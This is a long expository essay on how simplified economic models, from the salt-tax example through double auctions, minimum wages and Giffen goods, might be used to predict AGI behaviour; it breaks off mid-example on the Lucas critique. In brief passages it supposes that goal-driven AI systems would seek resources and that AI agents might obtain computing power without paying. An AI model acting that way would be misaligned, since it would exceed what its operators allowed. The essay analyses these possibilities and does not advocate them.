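# Simplified economic models as tools for predicting how AGI will behave

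## What is a supply-and-demand style model?

Economists predict prices, wages and sales with models, which are simplified descriptions of how people choose and how their choices affect one another. The best-known model, supply and demand, reduces a market to two lines on a graph. Most of the assumptions behind those lines are false in most real markets, but economists still use the model because it often correctly predicts the direction of a change. Since at least 2007, researchers have applied similar models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. They treat the AGI as if it were a rational consumer, an employee, a trader or a workforce, and work out how it would behave.

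### A market and a tax

In an invented market for salt, P is the price in dollars per sack and Q is the quantity in thousands of sacks a month. Buyers' demand is Q = 100 − 2P, so each extra dollar reduces the amount they want to buy by 2 thousand sacks a month. Sellers' supply is Q = −20 + 4P, so each extra dollar increases the amount they offer by 4 thousand sacks a month.

The two quantities are equal when 100 − 2P = −20 + 4P, which gives a price of 20 and a quantity of 60. Economists call this an equilibrium, a state in which nobody in the model has reason to change what they do. Trying other prices shows why the market settles there. At a price of 25, sellers offer 80 but buyers want only 50, so sellers with unsold salt cut their prices. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an open online textbook, describes the same pressure among students selling books. At a price of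 15, buyers want 70 but sellers offer only 40, so buyers who would otherwise go without bid the price up.

Now suppose the government charges sellers a tax of 6 per sack. A seller who charges P keeps P − 6, so supply becomes Q = −20 + 4(P − 6), or Q = −44 + 4P. Demand is unchanged. The lines now cross at a price of 24 and a quantity of 52. Buyers pay 4 more than before, and sellers keep 18, which is 2 less. The price rises by less than the tax because, as CORE Econ explains for a similar salt tax, buyers respond to the higher price by buying less, and the cost of producing the last unit falls when producers make less. The result is the same if buyers owe the tax instead, since sellers would then charge 18 and buyers would pay 24 including the tax.

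Comparative statics means predicting the direction in which an outcome moves when one condition changes, by comparing the equilibrium before and after. If demand is Q = a − bP, supply is Q = c + dP and the tax is t, the buyer's price rises by dt/(b + d), the seller's takings per sack fall by bt/(b + d), and the quantity falls by bdt/(b + d). Calculating the size of these changes requires data on b and d, but their direction is definite as long as both are positive, which only means that demand slopes down and supply slopes up. An official who has never taxed salt, and has no figures on it, can still predict that buyers will pay more, sellers will keep less and sales will drop.

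The sizes of the effects, however, depend on b and d, which somebody has to measure. Suppose buyers cared less about price, with a demand of Q = 70 − 0.5P. They would still buy 60 thousand sacks at a price of 20, so the two markets would look identical before the tax but different after it.

| Case | Buyers pay | Sellers keep | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Tax of 6, original demand | 24 | 18 | 52 |
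| Tax of 6, less price-sensitive buyers | 25.33 | 19.33 | 57.33 |

In the last row buyers bear almost nine tenths of the tax. Economists usually state the rule in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by one per cent. *Price Elasticity, Tax Incidence, and Sales Volume* (Eisenhauer, 2022) shows that the two sides' burdens are inversely proportional to their elasticities. In the original salt market supply is twice as elastic as demand at the starting point (1.33 against 0.67), so buyers bear 4 of the tax and sellers bear 2. Tax collectors favoured salt because people need it at almost any price, so taxing it raised revenue at the buyers' expense without reducing sales much.

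### The idealisations

An idealisation is an assumption that the user of a model knows to be false of the real system but makes anyway, to keep the model simple. The salt market model has several. There are many buyers and sellers, who act independently, and each is too small to move the price. All sacks of salt are identical. Everyone knows the prices at which others are trading, chooses consistently, and takes the best price available. Finally, nothing except the tax moves the supply or demand line. Economists call this last condition ceteris paribus, Latin for "other things equal", and it is easy to break. For example, a health campaign against salt in the month of the tax would shift the demand line, and the fall in sales would then reflect both the tax and the campaign.

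Real markets fall short of these conditions to different degrees. Wheat and rice markets come fairly close because they have many traders and a nearly uniform product. Retail markets do not, even online, where shoppers can compare prices in seconds. CORE Econ reports that in May 2022 British online shops charged between £20.59 and £37.20 for the board game Monopoly, which has a single maker. At the Fulton Fish Market in New York, about 35 dealers stood close together and customers could walk from stall to stall. Yet when the economist Kathryn Graddy collected data on 3,357 sales of whiting by one dealer, she found that Asian buyers paid on average about 7% less per pound than white buyers. Nothing else about the transactions seemed to explain the gap. In a market that fitted the model, white buyers would have bought from a cheaper dealer.

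A supply-and-demand model can still predict correctly when one of its assumptions is false. In the 1970s, the oil-exporting countries of OPEC restricted supply together instead of acting independently, but the price still settled where demand met the restricted supply.

Friedrich Hayek, otherwise a great defender of markets, raised the more basic objection that the model excludes by definition what people ordinarily mean by competing, such as undercutting a rival, advertising and improving the product. In 1946 he wrote that "perfect" competition means "the absence of all competitive activities". The model describes a market's equilibrium but includes little about how the market reaches it.

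### The general recipe

Nothing in the method is special to salt, or even to markets. CORE Econ's *Unit 2 Technology and incentives* sets out the steps of model-building in general terms, starting from a well-defined question. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Name the agents and what each of them wants.
2. State the limits on what they can do, such as a budget, a technology or a law.
3. Give a rule of choice. Usually each agent takes the best option that the limits allow.
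4. Work out how the choices affect one another and find the equilibrium.
5. Change one condition, find the new equilibrium and compare.

Irving Fisher carried out the last two steps with a physical model that used water. For his 1891 Yale thesis, he designed a tank of floating cisterns joined by levers, in which the position of a partition in each cistern represented the price of a good. When the water stopped moving, the model economy was in equilibrium. Fisher could then change the supply of one good and see how all the prices changed.

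Thomas Malthus's account of population is an example without a price. Population grows when incomes are above bare subsistence, and output per person falls as population grows, so the equilibrium income is at subsistence. An improvement in farming raises incomes only until population growth brings them back down. The model offers an explanation for why living standards stayed flat for centuries, but not for why farming improved, because the modeller sets the state of technology from outside. Economists call such quantities exogenous, and those determined within the model, here income and population, endogenous. The distinction matters for AGI because the modeller usually treats the AGI's aims as exogenous.

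### Utility and expected utility

The rule of choice in step 3 needs a way to write down what an agent wants. *Rationality*, an encyclopaedia entry by the economists Blume and Easley (2007), starts from preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options. They are transitive if an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. An agent who breaks transitivity can in theory be led through a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss, known as a money pump. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options.

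The word "utility" misleads many newcomers. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used it to mean an amount of pleasure, but modern economists use it only to record how someone ranks their options. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers 3, 2, 1 record that ranking as well as 300, 20, 1.

When outcomes depend on chance, the gaps between utilities start to matter. Suppose an agent can have either $36 for certain or a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent's utility is the number of dollars, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and the cash has a utility of 36, so the agent takes the ticket. If its utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the ticket has an expected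 utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the cash has a utility of 6, so it takes the cash. Economists call this second agent, which would give up the ticket for any sum above $25, risk-averse. Both agents are expected-utility maximisers, meaning that they pick the action with the highest expected utility. They differ only in their utility functions.

Rationality in this sense concerns how well an agent pursues its ends, whatever they are. It does not require selfishness or the maximisation of expected utility, though people often assume it does. A utility function can assign value to the welfare of strangers as easily as to the agent's own income. Blume and Easley count expected utility maximisation as "one small class of decision models" among several, though most writing about AGI has adopted it.

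### From markets to AGI

Several definitions of AGI share the same broad idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this description and objects that it leaves out physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and turns this into a percentage score based on tests psychologists use on people.

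People disagree about whether anyone has built AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was already here, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), Google DeepMind was still calling AGI close that same month. The researchers interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* were even further apart. One dated AGI to the first large language models, while others thought that today's systems fall short.

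Researchers apply the recipe to AGI in four main ways.

- As a single rational agent, the AGI has a goal and picks whatever action best serves it, and the model predicts what it will do to get its way.
- As a hired agent, it does a task for someone whose aims or information differ from its own, and the model predicts where the work will depart from what that person wanted.
- As a trader among traders, it buys and sells alongside many other systems, and the model predicts prices and the terms of deals.
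- As a supply of labour, it adds to the workers that firms can employ, and the model predicts wages and employment.

Forecasting how a single AGI will behave is an unusual use of economic theory. Blume and Easley stress that economists build decision models to explain the behaviour of large groups, not of any one person. Individual oddities might cancel out in a large group, but a forecast about a single AGI can't rely on that.

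People use such models partly because other methods of prediction have so little information to draw on. Extrapolation needs a record of past behaviour, and there is hardly any for AGI, which does not yet exist or, on the most generous view, has existed for a few months. Engineers could in principle predict a machine's behaviour from its design, but nobody has the design of a future AGI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) added that a system able to rewrite itself may after many generations look nothing like the one its makers built. He used microeconomics to argue that self-improvement pushes very different systems towards the same rational architecture, so an observer could predict their behaviour without knowing the details. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, unless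 something explicitly counteracts them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a general defence of this approach in 1971. He argued that it makes sense to predict a thing's behaviour by assigning it beliefs and desires when there is reason to think it is well designed for its ends and when working from the design itself is impractical. The second condition clearly holds for AGI. One argument for the first applies to AI but not to humans, which is that AI's builders have been trying to meet it. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe the field as an attempt to construct a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. The field may not have achieved this aim, but experiments can test how far existing systems choose in this way.

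At this stage, we can expect these models to predict at most the direction of a change, as the salt tax example did without any data. Nobody can measure the slopes for a system that nobody has, so directions may carry over to AGI but sizes will not. Even the directions depend on choosing the right agents and limits, and the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how to do that. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's forecasts were full of "opaque agents", black boxes presumed to resemble humans except for being cheaper and more numerous, when the important changes would come from opening the boxes and altering the minds inside. Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, that critics usually accuse economists of the reverse, of using agents too unlike humans. Economists' standard agents are identical, live forever, know everything and make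 no mistakes, and to a first approximation an economist could not tell whether such an agent was a human or an AI. Hanson argued that every workable model leaves out nearly everything, so we should ask in each case which omission would mislead most.

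## How can a model with false assumptions predict correctly?

We need to know why a model's predictions come true to judge which of its omissions would mislead us most. Real salt buyers don't know every price and don't always choose consistently, yet they buy less after a tax. Economists and philosophers have offered four explanations for such successes. Competition may remove anyone who behaves differently from the model. Limits such as budgets may leave people little room to behave differently. The rules of a market may push trade towards the equilibrium regardless of who is trading. Or so many different models may lead to the same result that the false details of any one of them hardly matter.

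### Judging a theory by its predictions

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that economists should judge a theory by the accuracy of its predictions rather than the realism of its assumptions. His first example was the law of falling bodies, which says that an object dropped in a vacuum falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. The formula also works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air. It fails badly for a feather in the same air, and it fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, where the air is thinner. Air pressure alone therefore doesn't determine whether the formula works. Friedman concluded that a list of the circumstances in which a theory works is part of the theory, and that scientists extend and revise the list with experience.

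Milton Friedman thought a model could predict people's behavior correctly even if its assumptions about them were false. An expert billiard player, for example, makes shots as if he knew the geometry and could calculate the angles in an instant. Nobody believes he actually does this, but a forecaster who assumed it would predict his shots well, because a player who couldn't get roughly the same results would not be an expert.

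We don't yet have enough of a record of AGI's behaviour to list from experience the circumstances in which a model of it works. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected more generally that Friedman's test gives no guidance in new circumstances. Anyone who wants to use an economic model on AGI therefore needs to know why it works for people and firms.

### Selection

Friedman did give a reason in the case of firms. A business that happens to act as if it were maximising profit will prosper and expand, and one that doesn't will lose money, whether its owner decides by habit or pure chance. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already worked out this idea in more detail. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still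 be driving the next day, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic pattern changes even if no traveller changes route.

Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose firm A makes a batch of goods with 10 workers and 2 machines, and firm B makes the same batch with 6 workers and 5 machines. If each worker costs 10 and each machine costs 15, A's batch costs 130 and B's costs 135. If the wage then rises to 15, A's batch costs 180 and B's costs 165. At a market price of 170, A makes a loss and eventually closes, while B survives. The industry then uses fewer workers per machine than before, as the textbook model predicts for owners who minimise costs. Yet both owners could truthfully say in a survey that they never adjust their workforce when wages change.

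The argument needs several conditions, which Alchian mostly spelled out:

- Some firms must already be doing what the new conditions reward, because the market can select only from what people actually try.
- Firms that make losses must shrink or close. Friedman noted the exception of a business that somebody keeps going with money from outside.
- The survivors must carry on behaving in the way that saved them, or others must copy them.
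- The new conditions must last long enough for the losers to run out of money.

Even where all of these hold, selection doesn't produce the full maximisation that the textbook assumes. A firm survives by making some profit, so it only has to be better than its actual rivals. Trial and error can also leave a firm short of the maximum. Alchian compared it to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never find the top of the mound.

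Long survival does not show that a firm is good at anything. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if their heirs continued the game. Similarly, a century-old company might have survived through skill, or through luck because very many companies started.

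Whether markets drive out irrational traders is an open question. Blume and Easley find it reasonable to assume that traders with incoherent beliefs about probability either don't last in financial markets or are too few to affect prices, but they say that whether such traders fare badly is an empirical question, to be tested against market data. They also point out that markets favour the fittest decision rules, whether or not those rules are rational. Selection therefore supports predictions about how a population of firms will shift much better than it supports predictions about what any one firm will do.

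### Budgets

Gary Becker assumed neither rationality nor selection in his 1962 paper *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. He imagined consumers who choose at random among the combinations of goods that use up their income. Peck (2004) sets out the algebra in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument*. Each person has an income I and spends a random share of it on a good with price p, where every share from zero to one is equally likely. The average share is one half, so average purchases are I/(2p).

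With an income of 100 and a price of 5, a person can buy anything from 0 to 20 units, and the average is 10 if every amount is equally likely. If the price doubles to 10, the most a person can buy falls to 10 units, and the average falls to 5. Demand slopes down although none of these people has any preferences. Peck shows that average purchases also fall when some shares of income are more likely to be spent on the good than others, provided that the distribution of shares stays the same when the price changes.

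Individuals are much less orderly. If each person makes a fresh random choice after the price doubles, a quarter of them will buy more. In Peck's simulation, the price fell from 2 to 1, and 4 of the 14 people whose purchases he lists bought less. But the average purchase across everyone in the simulation rose from 22.7 to 42.6 units.

Part of the fall from 10 to 5 happens because a higher price makes people poorer. Economists remove this effect by giving consumers enough extra income to afford what they bought before. Here the average person needs another 50, to pay 5 more on each of 10 units. With an income of 150 and a price of 10, average purchases are 7.5, which is still below 10. With compensated incomes, though, the fall may not appear in a small group. When Peck simulated ten people, they bought more on average after the price had doubled from 2 to 4, but a group of fifty bought less.

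Becker's other irrational consumers keep buying what they bought before, out of habit, for as long as they can. In the original example, without compensation, nobody can afford more than 10 units at a price of 10, so the half of the population that used to buy between 10 and 20 must cut back. If they cut back only as far as they have to, to 10 units, the population's average purchase falls from 10 units to 7.5.

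The budget alone predicts whether purchases rise or fall when a price changes, but the size of the change depends on what people want. Random choosers spend half their income on a good whatever it costs, so a 10% price rise always cuts their purchases by about 9%. Peck's illustrative figure for cigarettes is 6%, and for salt it would be lower still. The budget also doesn't explain the price itself. According to *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013), the economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker had shown how people respond to prices but not where prices come from. Becker also remarked that markets can be "quite rational" when households are not. Sundstrom (2014) cautions that this is true of the slope of demand but doesn't mean that the goods end up with the people who value them most.

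If rational and random consumers both buy less when the price rises, as Becker found, then a fall in purchases is not evidence that consumers are rational, though it is often treated as such. Becker accepted this. In a passage quoted by Murray (2024) in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, he wrote that the main evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational equally justifies treating them as if they were irrational. He still meant to defend the usual assumption of rationality, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi found odd. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), Shalizi asked why economists should keep an assumption because it makes no difference, and argued that institutions that stop people from spending more than they have are what really produce the result. He suggested that different institutions would lead to a different economics.

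### The rules of the market

Experimenters can directly study Kirzner's question about where prices come from. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) reported a series of markets he had run over six years. Each buyer received a card with the highest price they could pay for a unit, and each seller received a card with the lowest price they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Buyers called out bids, sellers called out offers, and anyone could accept one. Economists call this a double auction. After a few minutes the period ended, and the traders began again with the same cards.

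Because Smith had written the cards, he knew the supply and demand curves and could calculate the equilibrium price. In his first market, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, it was $2.00. Actual prices typically differed from it by about 12% in the first period and 3.5% in the fifth. The traders had none of the information that the textbook model assumes. Econlib's *Experimental Economics* reports that Smith found as few as four buyers and four sellers could be enough for prices to approach equilibrium.

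Edward Chamberlin had given similar cards to his students at Harvard, but he let them walk around the room and haggle in pairs, for one round only. In 42 of the 46 markets he reported in 1948, they traded more units than the equilibrium quantity. The contrast suggests that the rules matter a great deal, though Smith changed two things at once by making the bids public and repeating the market.

Gode and Sunder (1993) ran the double auction with computer programs in place of people. These "zero-intelligence" traders submitted random bids and offers, and had no memory, learning or aim. In one version, a program could name any price from 1 to 200. In the other, the rules prohibited loss-making trades, so a buyer could not bid above its value for the unit and a seller could not ask less than its cost. Gode and Sunder called this a budget constraint, although it limits each trade, whereas the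 one in Becker's model limits total spending. They measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total gain possible.

Across five markets with different supply and demand curves, efficiency without the constraint ranged from 49% to 90%, with an average of 78%. With the constraint it was at least 97% in every market and averaged about 99%. Human traders in the same markets averaged 98%.

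An invented market shows why the constraint matters so much. Four buyers value a unit at 30, 26, 22 and 12, and four sellers have costs of 10, 14, 18 and 28. The total gain is highest, at 78 − 42 = 36, when the first three buyers trade with the first three sellers. Without the constraint, random traders continue until everyone has traded, including the buyer who values the unit at 12 and the seller whose cost is 28. The total gain is then 90 − 70 = 20, or 56% of the maximum. With the constraint, the buyer who values the unit at 12 can never bid more than that, so only the seller with a cost of 10 could accept. The seller whose cost is 28 can sell only to the buyer who values the unit at 30. This buyer at 12 and seller at 28 are therefore usually left out, as in the best outcome. *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) makes the general point that the rules of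 a market cause high efficiency when traders stay within them.

But efficient trade does not guarantee equilibrium prices. In *Zero Not Enough* (1997), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the average price among constrained random traders comes close to equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves are roughly mirror images of each other. Suppose every seller has a cost of 10, every buyer values a unit at 30, and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is 10, because a seller without a customer would undercut any higher price. Random sellers don't respond to competition. They ask random prices of at least 10, so trades occur at prices scattered between 10 and 30, with an average above 10. Every trade still produces a gain of 20, so the market is fully efficient once every buyer has traded, even though the average price is above equilibrium.

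Cliff and Bruten then gave their programs a simple way to learn, by raising or lowering their profit margins in response to other traders' bids and offers. Prices now approached equilibrium in the lopsided markets too. Gjerstad and Dickhaut also devised trading strategies that bring double-auction prices to equilibrium or near it under various conditions. So the rules largely ensure that the right units are traded, but the price depends partly on the traders.

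Double auctions can fail to reach the equilibrium price with human traders as well. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports experiments in markets where that price would give nearly all the gains to one side. Prices still reached equilibrium when everyone was told the others' values and costs, but they consistently failed to when traders had market power, meaning the ability to move the price by holding back.

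### Results that many false models share

The biologist Richard Levins gave a different reason for trusting a false model. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg has used a model of predators and prey to explain how a model with false assumptions can predict correctly. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at a rate r, and predators catch them at a rate aVP. Predators die at a rate m, and b is the number of new predators for each prey eaten. Both populations stay constant when V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. Fishing for both species lowers r and raises m, so the equilibrium number of prey rises and the number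 of predators falls. Less fishing should have the opposite effect, and the biologist Umberto D'Ancona had noticed this in the Adriatic, where predators made up a larger share of the catch after the First World War had interrupted fishing.

The model makes some obviously false assumptions, such as that prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. Replacing that assumption with a maximum prey population, K, changes the equilibrium number of predators to (r/a)(1 − V/K) but does not change the formula for V, the equilibrium number of prey. Fishing still raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators, as long as some predators survive.

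Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among false models is not evidence of anything, since the models may share a false assumption that produces the result. Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that comparing the models is only the first step. It identifies the structure they share and supports the claim that where this structure exists, the result will tend to follow. We then have to observe whether the structure exists in the system we care about. Becker's argument fits this well. His rational, random and habitual consumers share almost nothing except a budget, and we can check whether real shoppers have budgets.

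In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik called an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the model's conclusion. The same assumption can be critical for one question and harmless for another. In the previous section's salt market, many sellers compete. Suppose instead that a single seller with the same costs takes over and sets the most profitable price.

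| Salt market | Many sellers: buyers pay | Many sellers: quantity | One seller: buyers pay | One seller: quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | 60 | 32 | 36 |
| Tax of 6 | 24 | 52 | 34.40 | 31.20 |
| Legal maximum price of 18 | 18 | 52 | 18 | 52 |

The tax raises the price and reduces sales in both markets, so competition is not a critical assumption for predicting the direction of those changes. It is critical for predicting how a legal price cap affects sales. The cap reduces sales from 60 to 52 when many sellers compete, but raises them from 36 to 52 when there is only one, because a single seller can no longer gain by keeping salt scarce. An official who used the competitive model on a monopoly would correctly predict the direction of the tax's effects, but would wrongly expect the cap to reduce sales.

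The economist Robert Sugden doubted that this is how people learn from models. In *Credible Worlds* (2000) he discussed Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coins on a board stand for households of two kinds. Schelling moved any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind. The board ended up sharply divided, even when each household would have been content as a local minority. Sugden argued that the board is an imaginary city, rather than a real one with some factors removed, and that we draw conclusions from it about real cities much as we would from studying a few real ones. He thought this inference was justified because the imaginary city is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how the world works. Checking a result against more models doesn't remove the need for this inference, since those models are imaginary cities too.

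Sugden's account describes economists' practice well, but it offers little help with AGI. People find Schelling's households credible because they have lived among households. Nobody is familiar with AGI in that way, and a story about an AGI may seem credible mainly because the AGI resembles a person.

### What has to carry over

A prediction that holds for one kind of agent carries over to another only if whatever made it true also applies to the new agent. If thousands of AI systems compete for customers and their owners shut down the ones that lose money, Alchian's argument applies to them as it does to firms, and the survivors may look like profit-seekers whatever their designers intended. A single AGI with a rich backer and no rivals has not gone through this selection, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to look like a profit-seeker.

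Becker's argument does not require agents to be rational. If many AI agents each buy computing power from a fixed allowance, then on average they will probably buy less when it costs more, however strangely they reason. An agent that can increase its allowance, or get computing power without paying, may not buy less. Gode and Sunder's result for random traders should also extend to AI traders in a double auction that rejects loss-making trades, but only for efficiency, not for prices. Experimenters can check this with existing systems. The result doesn't apply to deals that AI systems make with each other outside the auction.

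Agreement among models of AGI needs the most care to interpret. If every model in a set gives the AGI a fixed goal and implies that it will try to acquire resources, that conclusion may well be robust to the models' other assumptions. But adding more models of the same kind cannot show whether an AGI would have a fixed goal.

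## When do such models fail in a new setting?

Forecasting an AGI with a model of people or firms is an example of transfer, which means using a model that works in one setting to predict another. Nobody can yet check how well this transfer works, but economists have often moved models from one human economy to another, where they can compare the prediction with the result. Transfers can fail for several reasons, and each calls for a different precaution.

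### A false assumption that changes the answer

If many employers compete for workers and none is large enough to affect the wage, a minimum wage above the going rate makes some workers cost more than they add to revenue, so employment falls. In *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1994) tested this prediction after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour on 1 April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its minimum at $4.25. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states shortly before the increase and again about eight months after it, counting each part-time worker as half a full-time one.

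| Average staff per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

Before rounding, New Jersey restaurants gained 2.76 workers relative to Pennsylvania, or 13%. Most of this gap comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether New Jersey would have had a similar fall without the new law. Card and Krueger checked this by looking at New Jersey restaurants that already paid at least $5.00 and had little reason to react to the law. Those restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, almost as many as the Pennsylvania restaurants.

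Neumark and Wascher disputed the telephone data in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*. Using payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains, they found that employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania, whereas the telephone data showed a gain of 17.6% for comparable restaurants. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) traced the difference to a small set of restaurants owned by one franchisee. They also found that trends differed between weekly, fortnightly and monthly payroll reports. After they adjusted for this, hours worked grew equally in both states.

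*The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) studied 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. It counted the jobs that disappeared below each new minimum and the jobs that appeared at or slightly above it, using other states for comparison. Over five years, the two numbers were nearly equal. Affected workers' pay rose by 6.8%, and their employment rose by 2.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

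One possible explanation is that employers have power over wages. In a hypothetical town with L employed workers, an extra worker produces 20 − 0.05L dollars of output an hour, and employers must pay 5 + 0.1L dollars an hour to attract L workers. If many employers compete, they hire 100 workers at $15. A single employer stops at 60 workers and pays $11. To attract one more, it would have to pay $11.10 and give the other 60 a ten-cent raise. The new worker would therefore add $17.10 an hour to the wage bill but only $16.95 to output. A minimum wage removes this deterrent because the employer has to pay everyone the minimum whether or not it hires another worker.

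| Invented town | Many employers: wage | Many employers: workers | One employer: wage | One employer: workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage | 15 | 100 | 11 | 60 |
| Minimum of 16 | 16 | 80 | 16 | 80 |
| Minimum of 18 | 18 | 40 | 18 | 40 |

A $16 minimum wage reduces employment if many employers compete but raises it if there is only one, while an $18 minimum wage reduces it in both cases. Competition among employers is therefore a critical assumption, in Rodrik's sense, for predicting whether a moderate increase will raise or reduce employment, but not for predicting the direction of a very large increase's effect. Cengiz and colleagues found no sign that higher minimum wages eliminated more jobs than lower ones, up to about 59% of the median wage, and had little evidence beyond that level.

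These results don't prove that employer power is the explanation. An employer that hires more people also produces more, which should push its prices down. Yet the average price of a full meal in Card and Krueger's New Jersey restaurants rose from $3.35 to $3.41, while it barely changed in Pennsylvania. The results might also fit a competitive market in which employers respond only weakly to wages, because the estimates of Cengiz and colleagues don't rule out a fall in employment of up to 0.45% for each 1% rise in pay. For manufacturing, they estimated a fall of about 1.4%, though imprecisely. So the job losses that the competitive model predicts are hard to find in restaurants and shops but may occur in factories.

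### An exception that the theory allows

Under standard consumer theory, a rise in a good's price can lead people to buy more of it. Alfred Marshall, crediting Robert Giffen, wrote in 1895 that a rise in the price of bread could force poor families to give up meat and eat more bread. The economist George Stigler said that finding a real case would make someone famous in the profession, but for a century nobody found a convincing one.

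Suppose someone has 10 yuan a day and needs 2,000 calories. A portion of rice has 400 calories and costs 1 yuan. A portion of meat has 200 calories and costs 3 yuan, but tastes better. This person eats as much meat as they can while still getting enough calories, which means 4 portions of rice and 2 of meat. If the price of rice doubles to 2 yuan, the same diet would cost 14 yuan. They can now get 2,000 calories for 10 yuan only by eating 5 portions of rice and no meat, so they eat more rice. If the price then rises to 2.50 yuan, 10 yuan buys only 4 portions, so they eat less rice.

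Becker's budget argument does not rule this out, because it relies on stable spending shares, and here the share of income spent on rice rises from 40% to 100%.

In *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption* (2008), Jensen and Miller looked for the effect among poor city households in the Chinese provinces of Hunan and Gansu. Most of the households lived on less than a dollar per person per day. For five months, the researchers gave randomly chosen households vouchers worth 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off every 500 grams of the local staple. In Hunan this was rice, which cost about 1.20 yuan per 500 grams. Before, during and after the subsidy, everyone in the household reported what they had eaten the previous day.

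Among Hunan households that got less than 80% of their calories from rice, each 1% cut in the price of rice reduced consumption by about 0.45%. The smallest voucher, worth about 8% of the price, therefore reduced consumption by nearly 4%. Among households that got between 60% and 80% of their calories from rice, the reduction per 1% price cut was larger, at 0.64%. Households above 80% responded in the ordinary way and ate more rice when it was cheaper. Across the whole Hunan sample, each 1% price cut reduced consumption by only 0.22%, which could have been due to chance.

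Jensen and Miller had worked out from the theory where to look:

- Households must be poor enough to worry about getting enough calories.
- Their diet must be simple, with a staple and a tastier, more expensive food.
- The staple must be the cheapest source of calories, take up a large part of the budget and have no ready substitute.
- Households must not be so poor that they eat only the staple.

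The evidence for a reversal was much weaker in Gansu, where the staple was wheat. People there ate hardly any meat and could buy noodles and other wheat foods that the vouchers didn't cover.

A forecaster who knew only how a whole city's rice purchases respond to price would have wrongly predicted how these Hunan households would respond. Jensen and Miller did not expect the reversal to show up in market totals, because most buyers are outside this narrow range of poverty.

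### A relation that shifts when policy changes

Economists often measure how people responded to past changes and assume that people will respond to a new policy in the same way. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people's choices depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. The measured relation may therefore change as soon as a government tries to use it. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

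Robert Lucas used a tax credit for buying machines as one of his examples. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value to wear each year, and a firm pays 14% annual interest on the money to buy it. Owning the machine for a year costs the firm $29, with $14 in interest and $15 in lost value. Now suppose the government refunds 10% of the price of new machines.

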